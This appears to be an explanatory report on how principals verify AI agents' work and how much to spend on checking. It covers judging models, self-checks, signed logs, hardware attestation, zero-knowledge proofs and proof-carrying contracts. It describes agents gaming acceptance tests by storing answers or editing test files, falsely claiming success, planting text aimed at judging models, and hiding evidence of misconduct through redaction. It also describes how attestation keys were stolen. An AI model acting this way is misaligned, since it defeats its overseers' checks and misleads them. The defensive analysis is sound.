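Measurements suggest that shared errors are common. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt tasks from a benchmark of banking, law and consulting work ten times each. When all ten attempts gave the same value, that value was wrong 34% of the time. When the attempts disagreed, the most common value was right only 47% of the time, although at least one attempt had the right value in 74% of cases.

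Both problems arise in one of their examples, where a task asks for a company's annual revenue. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, and a third takes 120 million from the final version. All three give the figure in dollars, but the company reports in euros. A vote would choose the wrong number, and it couldn't correct the currency because all three attempts make the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues look up the values on which attempts disagree, and also check the agreed values against the source files. The model that made the attempts also does this checking. Across five benchmarks, the finished work scored on average 6.2 points higher than a single attempt with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 6.4 points higher with Opus. The method is expensive. About 26,000 attempts cost over $100,000, or roughly $4 each, so ten attempts at one task cost roughly $40 before any checking.

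### Judging models

A judging model is an AI model that compares the work with a list of criteria, called a rubric, and gives a verdict on each criterion. Its accuracy depends heavily on what it can inspect.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) compares five judging systems on 100 jobs done by a personal assistant. People had already graded these jobs on 2,586 criteria and marked about 30% as unmet. In an example job, a user asks the assistant to track February's spending and update a savings report. The assistant replies only that the report is up to date. The saved report gives $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account data show $1,832.48, an error that a judge can't detect by reading only the reply.

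All five systems ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and could read the reply. The F1 score in this table runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unmet criteria that the system found with the share of its alarms that were correct.

| System | What it inspects besides the reply | F1 | Cost for 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and log of actions | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | $388 |
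| Archipelago | Changes in the state | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and log of actions | 0.52 | $235 |

The largest gain came from checking the final state, such as the saved report, instead of relying on the reply. But access alone wasn't enough, since Agent-as-a-Judge could inspect everything and still scored lowest.

Sauron, which Sanayei and colleagues built, separates finding evidence from checking it. One model finds evidence and makes a claim, such as "the savings goal in the report is $20,000". Software compares exact values like this one with the source. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model call receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the first model's reasoning can't influence it. In a smaller test, removing these checks cut the cost by 40% and lowered F1 by 0.03. The 100 jobs were all in English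 and came from one assistant running on one model, so the scores may differ for other work.

### What an agent's own checks are worth

Agents usually check their work before delivering it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied these checks in ten agents that do tasks by typing commands into a computer. They identified when each agent first had a complete solution, recreated that solution and ran the benchmark's official test on it. They compared the outcome with the results of the agent's own checks.

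The agents checked 99.53% of their solutions but detected only 61.43% of the wrong ones. They repaired about half of the errors they detected. When an agent reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time, but when its checks found no error, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time.

Self-checking was still worthwhile for the agents, whose success rate rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. But a principal learns little from reading "I tested it and it works", and should run a separate check if the result matters.

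### Checking selected steps

A verifier can also check an agent's steps during the job. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, trained a small model to score each step that a coding agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent generates alternatives and the small model picks the best. They tested this on 500 software problems, using the agent model MiniMax-M2.7:

| Method | Problems solved | Cost relative to no checking |
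|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.47% | 1.00 |
| Small model checks selected steps (3.43% of them) | 77.20% | 1.09 |
| Agent's own model checks every step | 75.27% | 3.35 |
| Agent's own model picks the best of three finished attempts | 75.85% | 3.50 |

Checking every step more than tripled the cost without solving more problems. Selective checking brought a modest gain of 1.73 percentage points, and results varied by about a point between repeated runs. A second agent model improved by a similar amount, from 72.60% to 74.27%. The cost figures exclude the cost of running the small model.

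The last row is more relevant to delivered work. At least one of the three attempts was correct for 82.20% of the problems, so a perfect judge would have gained almost seven points over no checking. The actual judge gained only 0.38 points because it often failed to pick a correct solution when there was one among the three.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Suppose the company orders a program that converts dates between formats, and the acceptance test contains 20 dates. An agent can pass by writing a program that stores those 20 answers instead of converting dates. It can also change the test files if it has access to them. An agent may do either without planning to deceive, because it keeps revising its work until the test passes.

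In the study by Luo and colleagues, agents may have deliberately gamed their own checks in some of the cases where wrong solutions passed, but the figures don't separate these cases from those where the checks were weak.

Sanayei and colleagues tested whether judges can spot gaming. They planted 13 kinds of fault in records of agents' work, including shortcuts that exploit the test and false claims of success, and paired each faulty record with a clean one, making 637 pairs. The judge Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty records and 2% of the clean ones. Autorubric, which by default reads only the reply, flagged 51% of the faulty records and 68% of the clean ones. When given the full log of actions, it flagged 84% of the faulty records and 13% of the clean ones. Because the researchers planted the faults, these rates measure how well judges detect gaming, not how often agents do it.

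The company can make the test harder to game by keeping the test files out of the agent's reach and using new cases after delivery. The contract can still fix the test before work begins by specifying how the cases will be generated and including the hash of a secret random number. After delivery, the company reveals the number, and both sides use it to generate the same 20 new dates. A program that only stored the old answers will fail, and the company can't choose cases to get the result it wants.

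### Rubrics and subjective work

As a rubric becomes more specific, two judges are more likely to agree, but an agent can also satisfy the wording more easily without producing good work. For example, "The headline is readable from three metres" is easier to judge consistently than "The poster looks professional", but an ugly poster can still meet the headline criterion. The company may therefore want several specific criteria and one overall judgment by a person.

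The wording of a rubric can matter more than the quality of the judge. Sauron and the human graders disagreed on 65 of the 2,586 criteria, and 62 of those disagreements were about what the criterion meant rather than what the evidence showed. In 48 of the 65, Sauron applied the criterion more strictly than the human graders, often failing the work over the criterion's literal wording or one minor part of it. If a rubric requires "the date, time and address of the sale", the contract should state whether a missing postcode means failure.

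A stronger judging model can still read a task too literally. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) compared two judging models on a task that asked for the fifth-closest match to a search query. The stronger model was better at finding evidence, but both made this mistake. One checklist included a check that the delivered file matched the ranking in the agent's log, but no check that the ranking itself was right.

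The agent also supplies much of what the judge reads, so it can try to influence the verdict. It might exaggerate what it did or include text aimed at the judging model. Sanayei and colleagues cite earlier research which found that an answer's length and position affected judges' verdicts, and that models favoured their own writing. The principal can reduce these risks by having the judge look up the evidence itself, treat everything in the delivery as material to examine and never as instructions, and ignore the agent's description of its own work. A person should also review work with serious consequences.

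### Human review

A human reviewer needs the work, the brief and enough time to compare them. The long professional tasks described earlier took almost two hours each to review. A poster takes a minute or two, but without the brief the reviewer can easily miss a wrong date. The reviewer also cannot see how the agent did the work.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) recommends that people verify agents' outputs, such as financial transactions and messages to outsiders, before they affect real systems. The company's post is one such message.

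They also argue that layers of protection work well together if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Suppose a program and a person each miss 20% of bad posters. If their misses are independent, 4% of bad posters get past both, but if they miss the same posters, 20% do. The company should therefore combine checks that look for different things, such as a program that compares the date with the brief and a person who judges the design.

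### What each procedure can establish

| Procedure | What it needs | What a pass establishes | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | The result and an agreed test | The result has the tested properties | Often under 1% of the price, plus writing the test | Anything the test leaves out |
| Full re-execution | The program, input and environment | The agent's output matches a correct run of the program | About the same as the job | Errors in the program or input; unreliable if outputs vary |
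| Bisection | A record of every step and a challenger | The disputed step is correct | Small for the verifier; about the whole job for the challenger | The same as full re-execution |
| Comparison of three runs | Three separate results and a rule for agreement | Enough of the runs agree | About three times the job in total | Errors the runs share; collusion |
| Judging model | The result, a rubric and access to evidence | The model found that the work meets the criteria | About $3 per job for Sauron | Misread criteria; evidence it didn't find |
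| Human review | The result, the brief and a person's time | A person found the work acceptable | From a minute for a poster to $86 for a long task | Hidden faults; details the reviewer overlooks |

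## Evidence about how the work was run

Checking a finished poster won't reveal whether the agent copied the company's contacts while it was logged in, so the principal also needs evidence about what the agent did during the job. Wang and colleagues ask for tool traces and hardware attestation at level 3. Other researchers propose zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a particular computation ran, and contracts under which an agent must prove that an action is allowed before taking it.

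### Tool traces

In Wang and colleagues' design, the sandbox builds the tool trace by logging each call the agent makes to an outside service. When the agent publishes the company's poster, the log entry might contain the time, the account, the caption and a hash of the image.

Hashes also protect the log. Each entry often includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an early entry changes every hash after it. The agent signs the finished log and returns it with the result. The company checks the signature and the hashes, then compares the entries with the contract's terms, which were one post to one account with the approved image. This check works even for jobs that nobody can repeat exactly, such as browsing the web.

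A valid signature shows that the log hasn't changed since the agent signed it, but not that the log was complete. The agent's owner runs the sandbox and can leave out an entry before signing. The owner can also copy the company's access token and use it on another computer, where the sandbox logs nothing. Xu and colleagues use signed logs in their image marketplace and acknowledge that such logs make an audit possible without proving that the work was correct.

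The company should compare the log with records the agent doesn't control, such as the social network's own list of posts and logins. If a post appears there but not in the log, the company has a reason to withhold payment and cancel the token.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can run software in a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read or alter, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The hardware can also sign a statement of which software it loaded. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a version that covers both an Intel processor and the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the AI model. An attestation check has four steps:

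1. Measurement. As the protected software starts, the hardware computes a hash of it.
2. Quote. The processor signs this measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU supplies its own signed report. The principal normally sends a fresh random number for the quote to include, so that the agent can't reuse an old one.
3. Comparison. The principal checks the signatures and compares the measurement with the value it expects. Even a small change to the software produces a different measurement.
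4. Release. If the values match, the principal sends its private inputs, encrypted so that only the protected software can read them. The company's photographs of an unreleased product leave its computers at this step.

When the job is finished, Wang and colleagues use a further attestation to tie the result to the same enclave.

The comparison works only if the principal knows what the software does. A company can read an open-source program, build it and calculate the expected measurement. If the agent's code is secret, the company can confirm that the program is the same one that ran last week, but not that it is safe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, suggests a workaround in which an AI model inspects the secret code inside an enclave and publishes only a score, though the company then has to trust the model's inspection.

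Attestation shows which program ran, but not whether it did the task well. An attested image model can still produce an image with the wrong date. An attested agent can follow a malicious instruction it reads on a web page, and attestation won't reveal this because the instruction changes the agent's behaviour but not its software. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that if the agent sends its work to an AI model outside the enclave, that model's provider can see the private inputs.

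### What attestation costs and how attackers have broken it

Running a model in an enclave reduces throughput only slightly if the operator configures the system well. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a 4–8% loss in throughput on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, with smaller losses for larger batches and inputs. On the newer B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid of the company Confidential.ai measured a loss of about 1–3%. Badly configured systems lost 30–40%.

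Most of the difference came from how the software sent instructions to the GPU. Each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer because it had to cross an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, protection made each step 2.41 times as long, but 1.04 times as long when the software bundled the instructions together. These measurements exclude the time to start the enclave and check the quote, which could matter more for a short job such as publishing a post.

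Attestation is secure only if its signing keys stay secret. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that extracted such keys from Intel and AMD processors, including some from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). The outlet also reported that two other attacks had come out weeks earlier. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a valid quote for software that isn't running. The researchers also used the keys to get around NVIDIA's GPU protection, so an AI job could run unprotected while appearing protected. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations.

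The attack requires physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek. That rules out most strangers on the internet, but the company wants protection from the agent's owner, who may keep the server in their own office. If the agent runs in a large data centre, the owner would need help from someone inside. A company that relies on attestation therefore has good reason to ask who houses the server.

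### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation followed stated rules. It doesn't reveal the private numbers the computation used or depend on trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint of the model's weights. It then runs the model, keeps the intermediate values, and proves that they satisfy the equations that define the model.

Checking every equation separately would take too long, so most provers for large models use a method called sumcheck. The provider claims that a sum over a huge number of terms has a certain value. The verifier replies with a random number, which reduces the claim to one about half as many terms, and they repeat this until almost nothing is left to check. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. The verifier is extremely unlikely to accept a false claim, because that would require random numbers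 that hide the error. A hash function can generate the random numbers, so the provider can produce the whole proof alone and attach it to the answer.

Anyone who has the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof can run the check without a signature from the agent or a chip maker. If the proof is valid, the answer came from the committed model.

As *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) points out, a proof that a model ran correctly will pass even if the model confidently made up a fact. Zero-knowledge proofs also hide less than their name suggests. In the system Wang (2026) describes in *NanoZK*, the proof hides the model's weights from the verifier, but the provider still sees the prompt. If the company hired an agent to sort its customer list, such a proof wouldn't hide the list from the agent.

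Proving was practical only for small models until 2026. The table adds two systems from November 2026 to the figures collected by Xia and colleagues. The hardware and security settings differ, so small differences between the figures mean little.

| System | Model | Parameters | Published proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 124 million | 174 tokens a minute |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 86 tokens a minute |
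| zkLLM (2024) | A larger language model | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens in about 13 minutes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | About 110 tokens a second |

Within a single system, proofs take longer for larger models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving a 16-token input took 104 seconds for GPT-2 small, 222 seconds for GPT-2 medium and 526 seconds for GPT-2 large.

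Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, takes about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. At FlashProve's rate, proving 1,000 tokens takes about nine seconds.

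Sable and FlashProve both produce proofs for modified versions of models that calculate entirely in whole numbers. A proof needs exact arithmetic, but models normally use rounded decimals, and the results vary slightly between machines. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model matched the original's next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, FlashProve's researchers compared 192 ordinary answers with their whole-number model's choices, and none matched at every position. A provider that wants to prove an exact match therefore has to serve the whole-number version from the start. Solberg notes that FlashProve can also check a stored answer against a looser standard, but a pass then gives weaker assurance because the answer may depart from the model's top choices.

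FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, and its main benchmark checked only one generated token per request. Sable covers the whole answer, including any random sampling. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and enough of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Its proof for a 4,096-token request is about 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

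If a principal accepts weaker evidence than a full proof, it can be produced much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a system in which the provider commits to all of the model's intermediate values and then reveals a small connected sample of them for checking. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. The evidence is weaker because the sample can miss a change elsewhere in the computation.

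### Agent-OSI's comparison

In Agent-OSI, from February 2026, Xu and colleagues compared signed logs, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs in words, without measuring them against one another. Here is their assessment next to the published measurements:

| Evidence | Xu and colleagues' assessment | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Signed logs | Negligible overhead, but no proof of correctness | No separate figure |
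| Attestation | Low, nearly constant delay per call; requires trust in the hardware | 1–8% of throughput on a well-configured system; 30–40% on a badly configured one |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Orders of magnitude more time and memory than the job; best for small models or occasional checks | 41–50 times the running time for Sable; 72–94 times the GPU time for FlashProve |

The ranking still holds, but the advice to use proofs only for small models is out of date. A principal could now pay for a proof of one important answer from a large model, though proving every answer would still be very expensive. Xu and colleagues had an image generator in mind, but the new measurements are all for language models, so the company can't learn from them what it would cost to prove which model drew its poster.

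Xu and colleagues mention attacks that leak secrets from enclaves, but a principal should now also consider whether the agent's owner can physically reach the server. If the owner can, a zero-knowledge proof has an advantage because there is no hardware key to steal.

### Proofs before each action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (October 2026) uses a family's contract with a travel agency to show how to check an action before it happens. The agency's agent runs inside the Airlock, which controls its access to booking, email and payment tools. Before each call to these tools, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the contract's clauses will still hold. A small program checks the proof, and the call runs only if the proof passes.

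Ciliberto and colleagues write the clauses as conditions on a record of the trip. In simplified form:

money committed ≤ €2,000, and
recipients of the passport ⊆ {consulate}, and
rating(*h*) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel *h*

The middle condition allows the passport to go only to the consulate. Suppose the agent wants to spend €900 on the Hotel Aurora, which the agreed AI model has rated 8. The agent proves that the booking keeps total spending within €2,000 and that the rating is high enough, and the booking goes through. It can then divide the remaining €1,100 among the other nights in any way, because the contract limits the total and not each payment.

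Next, the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, asking for the passport to be sent to a new address. The agent believes the email and tries to send the passport. The Airlock blocks it without having to detect the trick, because the address isn't the consulate's and so no valid proof exists. The agent later tries to collect the agency's €300 fee while the visa is still pending, and the checker rejects that too.

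The Airlock writes the statement that the agent has to prove, because an agent that wrote its own could prove something true but irrelevant. The statement covers every outcome the tool might have, including those that depend on information hidden from the agent or on changes that happen while the checker is working. The agent or a separate program has to find the proof, which can be hard, but checking a finished proof is much easier. After a rejection, the agent gets an error message and can try a different action.

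### What the parties must formalise, and what they can't

Before the agent starts, someone has to write the following in precise terms:

- the facts the Airlock will track, such as money committed, bookings and recipients of the passport
- the clauses that must always hold, and the goal that releases the fee
- what each tool might do when the agent uses it, including fees and failures
- what the agent may see, and how the contract ends if the agent never reaches the goal

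Writing formal descriptions is a lot of work for one holiday, so Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reviewed templates and reusable modules. A payment tool, for example, would then need a formal description only once.

Some requirements, such as whether a hotel suits a family, can't be checked with a formula. For these, the proof shows only that the agreed AI model gave a high enough rating. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating, and the family could still end up in a bad room.

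A proof also can't show that the formal clauses match what people wanted. The contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match, so the agent could satisfy every clause by booking a useless trip. Ciliberto and colleagues propose software that searches for such cases and shows them to the parties before they sign.

Showing that the records match what happened also requires other evidence. For example, the Airlock may record a payment as within budget while the hotel adds a charge that its own rules forbid. Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties list their assumptions, such as that the hotel will follow its own rules, and agree on who is responsible for each.

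The theory was checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but the work did not test whether agents can find the required proofs quickly enough in ordinary use. An agent that can't find a proof in time can't act, so a family relying on one to book a hotel might be left without a room, though their money and passport would be safe.

### Publishing the poster

All four methods can apply to the publishing step, but they help at different times and against different faults.

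A tool trace lets the company check afterwards that the agent made one call to the right account and that the image's hash matches that of the approved poster. The trace takes few resources to produce and is useful in a dispute, but it doesn't stop a bad post, and a dishonest owner can hide a second post.

Attestation happens before the company hands over its access token. It's most informative if the software on the agent's machine is a simple publishing program that refuses any image without the approved hash, because the company can read the program and know what it will do. Attesting a general-purpose agent is much less informative, because what the agent posts depends on what it reads. Attestation also makes the trace more credible if it covers the software that writes the trace, since the owner then can't replace that software without detection with a version that omits entries.

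A zero-knowledge proof is a poor fit for this step. It could show that a particular model wrote the caption, but the company cares more about whether the caption is right. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is meant to cover the model's work and the tools its provider hosts with a single proof. But the social network runs on someone else's servers, so a proof of the provider's computation doesn't establish that the post appeared. The company can check whether it did by looking at its own page.

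Proof-carrying contracts fit best, because publishing is irreversible and its main conditions are easy to write down. The Airlock would hold the access token, and the contract might allow one post, to one account, before Friday, with an image that has the approved hash. If a commenter on the company's page told the agent to publish a different image, the agent couldn't prove that the new image was allowed.

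The description of the publishing tool would need to cover the case where the connection fails just after the agent sends the post, which may or may not have appeared. If the Airlock counts only confirmed posts, the agent can prove that it still has one post left, try again and publish twice. The Airlock should therefore count the post before sending it, even though a failed attempt then leaves the agent unable to retry until someone checks the page.

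None of the four methods catches a wrong date on an approved poster, so the company still has to check the date before approval. The Airlock also depends on attestation, which the parties use to confirm which version of its software is running. A dishonest host with a stolen attestation key could therefore run an altered Airlock that skips the proofs.

### Complete logs and private data

A more detailed log makes it easier for a verifier to find misconduct, but it also does more damage if it leaks. A full record of the publishing job could include unreleased photographs, customer messages and the agent's working methods. It could also include the company's access token, because software often sends the token with each request. Anyone who read that log could then post in the company's name.

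Wang and colleagues combine hashing with redaction, in which the agent removes private parts of the log under an agreed policy. They don't specify a method, but one that works is to hash each field of an entry separately and sign the list of hashes. To hide a customer's name, the agent deletes the name but leaves its hash in place. The verifier can still see where the entry falls in the sequence, that something is missing from it, and that nobody has changed the visible fields.

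A hash also allows limited checks on hidden content. If the company has the approved poster, it can compare hashes to confirm that the agent published the same file, even if the log doesn't contain the image. In a dispute, the agent can reveal the hidden text to a verifier, who hashes it to confirm that it's the original.

Hashing alone doesn't protect information that someone can guess. A five-digit postcode has only 100,000 possible values, so a computer can hash them all almost instantly and look for a match. The agent should combine each private field with a long random number before hashing it, and keep that number secret. Later deleting both the number and the original text makes the field unrecoverable but leaves the rest of the log checkable.

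Redaction keeps the company from judging the hidden content. If the agent hides a caption, the company can't tell from the log whether the caption insulted a customer. An agent can also label evidence of its own misconduct as private. The contract should therefore list the fields that the agent may hide, and the type of action, its time and its destination should normally stay visible. Without the destination, the company could learn little from a log of the customer-sorting job about whether the list went to a stranger.

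Sometimes even the destination is sensitive, for example when it identifies a patient's doctor. The agent could then give the full log only to a verifier that both sides trust, or use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the hidden recipient is on an approved list. A proof about a short list takes far less computation than a proof about a whole AI model.

It's often better to keep private data away from the agent. In the travel contract, the Airlock holds the passport and sends it directly to the consulate. The agent never sees the contents, so they can't end up in its log, and the family can still see who received the passport. The company could treat its access token the same way, by letting the agent request a post without holding the token.

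## Choosing a level for an agent that may make mistakes

A check is worth buying if it prevents more loss than it costs. The comparison is easiest for an agent that makes honest mistakes at the same rate whether or not anyone checks its work. An agent that cheats may change its behavior when it is checked, so the calculation for it is different.

### The basic rule

Suppose a result is bad with probability p, and a bad result that gets through costs the principal L. A check costs κ and catches a share ρ of the bad results. The chance that a result is bad and the check misses it is p(1 − ρ), so the expected cost of a level is

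κ + L·p·(1 − ρ)

The principal should choose the level with the lowest expected cost. With no check, κ and ρ are both zero, which leaves L·p.

Say that 10% of an agent's posters contain an error. Automated tests of the date, logo and size cost $0.50 per poster and catch 60% of the bad ones. Human review costs $8 and catches 95%. The best choice depends on how much damage a bad poster does:

| Loss from a bad poster | No check | Automated tests | Human review |
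|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | **$0.50** | $0.70 | $8.03 |
| $50 | $5.00 | **$2.50** | $8.25 |
| $1,000 | $100.00 | $40.50 | **$13.00** |

Tests are better than no check when 0.50 + 0.04L is less than 0.10L, or once L exceeds about $8.33. Review is better than tests when 8 + 0.005L is less than 0.50 + 0.04L, or once L exceeds about $214. A company that compared review only with no check would start paying for review once L exceeded about $84, although tests are the better choice until L reaches about $214.

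The company could also run the tests first and have a person review whatever passes. If the two checks miss errors independently, together they catch 98% of them. The reviewer sees only the 94% of posters that pass, so the two checks together cost $8.02 per poster. This combination beats both tests alone and review alone once L exceeds about $198. If the tests catch only errors that the reviewer would have caught anyway, the combination has no advantage over review alone, because the tests cost 50 cents per poster and save only 48 cents of review.

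### What happens after a rejection

The basic rule leaves out the cost of replacing a bad poster once the error is caught. If a replacement costs $3, catching an error saves L − 3 instead of L, so both thresholds rise by $3.

Checks also reject good work, and replacements can be bad. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the cost of repeating a task until a result passes. Suppose the tests also reject 5% of good posters. Each attempt then passes with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 89.5%, so the company needs about 1.12 attempts per accepted poster. About 4.5% of accepted posters (0.04/0.895) are bad. The basic rule gives 4% because it assumes every rejection leads to a good poster.

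### When a cheap check has stopped working

The share of errors that a check catches can fall without anyone noticing. For example, a program that reads the text on posters may fail on a new font. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) models this problem for agents that pass work to one another. Its four levels are no check, an independent reviewer, an automated test, and a more expensive check that repeats the work and compares the results.

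In their model, an agent receives a faulty input with probability μ and introduces an error of its own with probability g. Checks catch only the inherited errors. If λ is the loss from a bad result, moving up from level v − 1 to level v pays when

κ_v − κ_{v−1} ≤ λ(1 − g)μ(ρ_v − ρ_{v−1})

The left side is the extra price, and the right side is the extra loss that the higher level prevents. The factor 1 − g appears because catching a wrong date in the brief doesn't prevent the loss if the agent then spoils the poster in some other way. If (1 − g)μ equals p, this is the basic rule applied one step at a time. If most errors come from the agent, even a perfect check of the brief saves little.

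The automated test can be in a healthy or a degraded state. The principal can't see which, so it uses a noisy signal to estimate the probability b that the test has degraded. If a degraded test keeps a fraction δ of its power, its expected catch rate is ρ[1 − (1 − δ)b]. Anand and Singh prove that, under certain conditions, the principal should use the test only while b is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it should switch to whichever of the other three options is cheapest overall, which may be not checking at all.

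The poster example shows why. Suppose the tests catch 60% of errors when healthy and 12% when degraded:

- If a bad poster costs $20, the company should drop the tests once it is more than about 73% sure that they have degraded. Human review costs $8 and would save at most $1.90 per poster, so the company should stop checking.
- If a bad poster costs $50, the tests remain worth 50 cents even when the company is certain that they have degraded.
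- If a bad poster costs $150, the company should switch to human review once it is about 31% sure.

A failing test doesn't make the alternatives cheaper, so if choosing review over no check wasn't worth $8 before the tests failed, it still isn't.

This advice depends on Anand and Singh's simplifying assumptions that the signal about the test's health arrives whichever level the principal chooses, and that the choice doesn't affect later errors. A company that stops running its tests may also stop learning whether they work again, so in practice it has a reason to repair them or run them occasionally. The proof also requires the agent's error rate to stay the same when the test degrades. When Anand and Singh let that rate rise, the simple pattern failed in 9 of 500 randomly generated cases.

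The main results are mathematical, and almost all the experiments are simulations of the same equations. In one simulation, 13.7% of results had errors when the level was adjusted to the signal, compared with 18.3% under the best fixed mixture of levels at the same cost. The gain disappeared when the signal carried no information. The only test with a real AI model was a pilot with four tasks and eight claims to check. The model got everything right, and the pilot didn't include a degraded check.

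### Why a small difference can change the whole choice

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, ask when an employee should hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check it. The employee chooses a probability d of delegating and how much effort to put into checking. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

(1 − d)·W + d·(A + V + r·W)

Here W is the cost of doing the task by hand, A is the cost of running the AI, and V is the cost of checking. r is the chance that the AI makes an error and the employee catches it, so r·W is the expected cost of redoing the task. Both V and r rise with checking effort. The employee weighs the total cost against a benefit from success and a loss from failure.

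For any given amount of checking, the employee's net benefit is linear in d, the share of tasks delegated. If delegating one task in ten is better than delegating none, delegating all ten is better still. The best choice is therefore to delegate every task or none, and a small change in ability can switch it from one to the other.

With the paper's default numbers, the employee succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. An employee who is poor at spotting the AI's errors does best to work by hand if the task takes them 1.39 units of effort. If it takes 1.41 units, they do best to delegate everything and check nothing, and the success rate drops by ten percentage points.

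An improvement in checking ability can have a similar effect. An employee for whom the task takes 1 unit of effort does it by hand until their checking ability reaches a certain point. They then delegate everything and catch about 35% of the AI's errors. Their success rate falls slightly, from 75% to 74.1%, but the effort they save makes up for it.

The move from unchecked to checked delegation is smoother in this model because checking effort can increase gradually from zero. With named levels, effort increases in steps, because no one can buy a small fraction of a human review. In the poster example, raising L from $213 to $215 moves the company from a 50-cent check to an $8 one.

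At such a boundary, the person choosing is almost indifferent between the options, but others may not be. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the employer usually has more at stake than the employee, so a switch that hardly affects the employee can leave the employer much worse off. They show that the switch becomes gradual if delegating more of the work brings a rising extra cost. Overestimating the AI's success rate makes excessive delegation more common.

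Huang and colleagues use records of a clinician reading chest X-rays to show how real data could fit the model. Across 38 cases, the clinician's findings fully matched those of the experts 44.7% of the time without AI and 39.5% with it. The AI's own findings fully matched 36.8% of the time. Using the AI cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. This one-person example illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

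### Whether checking will get cheaper

The price of a check matters as much as the error rate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that automation gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while human checking doesn't. It models the cost of a human check as

w(S)·t/S

where S is the checker's expertise, w(S) is the wage that expertise commands, and t is how long it takes for the truth about the result to emerge. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad investment can take years. Expertise speeds up checking, but it also raises the wage. If an expert works twice as fast as a novice but charges 2.5 times as much, the expert's check costs 25% more.

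Part of this argument is true by definition. The paper counts a check as human verification only until it becomes a measurement that software can do, such as an automated test of a program. The paper then reclassifies it as execution, so only the expensive checks still count as human verification. A company choosing a level cares about the total cost, which can fall even if the remaining human work doesn't get cheaper.

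AI verifiers are a more direct challenge. The judging system Sauron cost about $3 per job, while an expert's review of a long professional task cost $86, although the jobs were different. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that if checking is hard only because nobody has invested in evaluation tools, it should get easier as the tools improve.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* allows for AI verifiers that get cheaper with computing power, but objects that they may share the blind spots of the agents they check, which gives false confidence. A cheap verifier can also be a weak one. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) found that one inexpensive verifier missed 12% of a very small model's errors but 55% of those of a larger model, whose mistakes were subtler. On harder problems, stronger verifiers missed only 5% to 9% of errors, but one of them rejected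 46% of answers when only 39% were wrong. These were older models, so the rates may differ now.

Suppose the company can buy an AI judge for $1 per poster that supposedly catches 80% of errors. The judge beats the automated tests once L exceeds $25, and it raises the L above which human review is the best choice from $214 to about $467. If a bad poster costs $400, the company will use the judge and expect to pay $9 per poster. If the judge actually catches only half of the errors, the expected cost is really $21 per poster, compared with $10 for human review.

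Cheaper AI verifiers therefore weaken the argument when the evidence is available and someone has measured how many errors the verifier misses. The argument is much stronger for work such as corporate strategy, where it may take years to find out whether the advice or the check was any good.

### Getting the error rate or the loss wrong

Both thresholds in the poster example are inversely proportional to p:

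| Error rate | Tests beat no check above | Review beats tests above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $42 | $1,071 |
| 10% | $8.33 | $214 |
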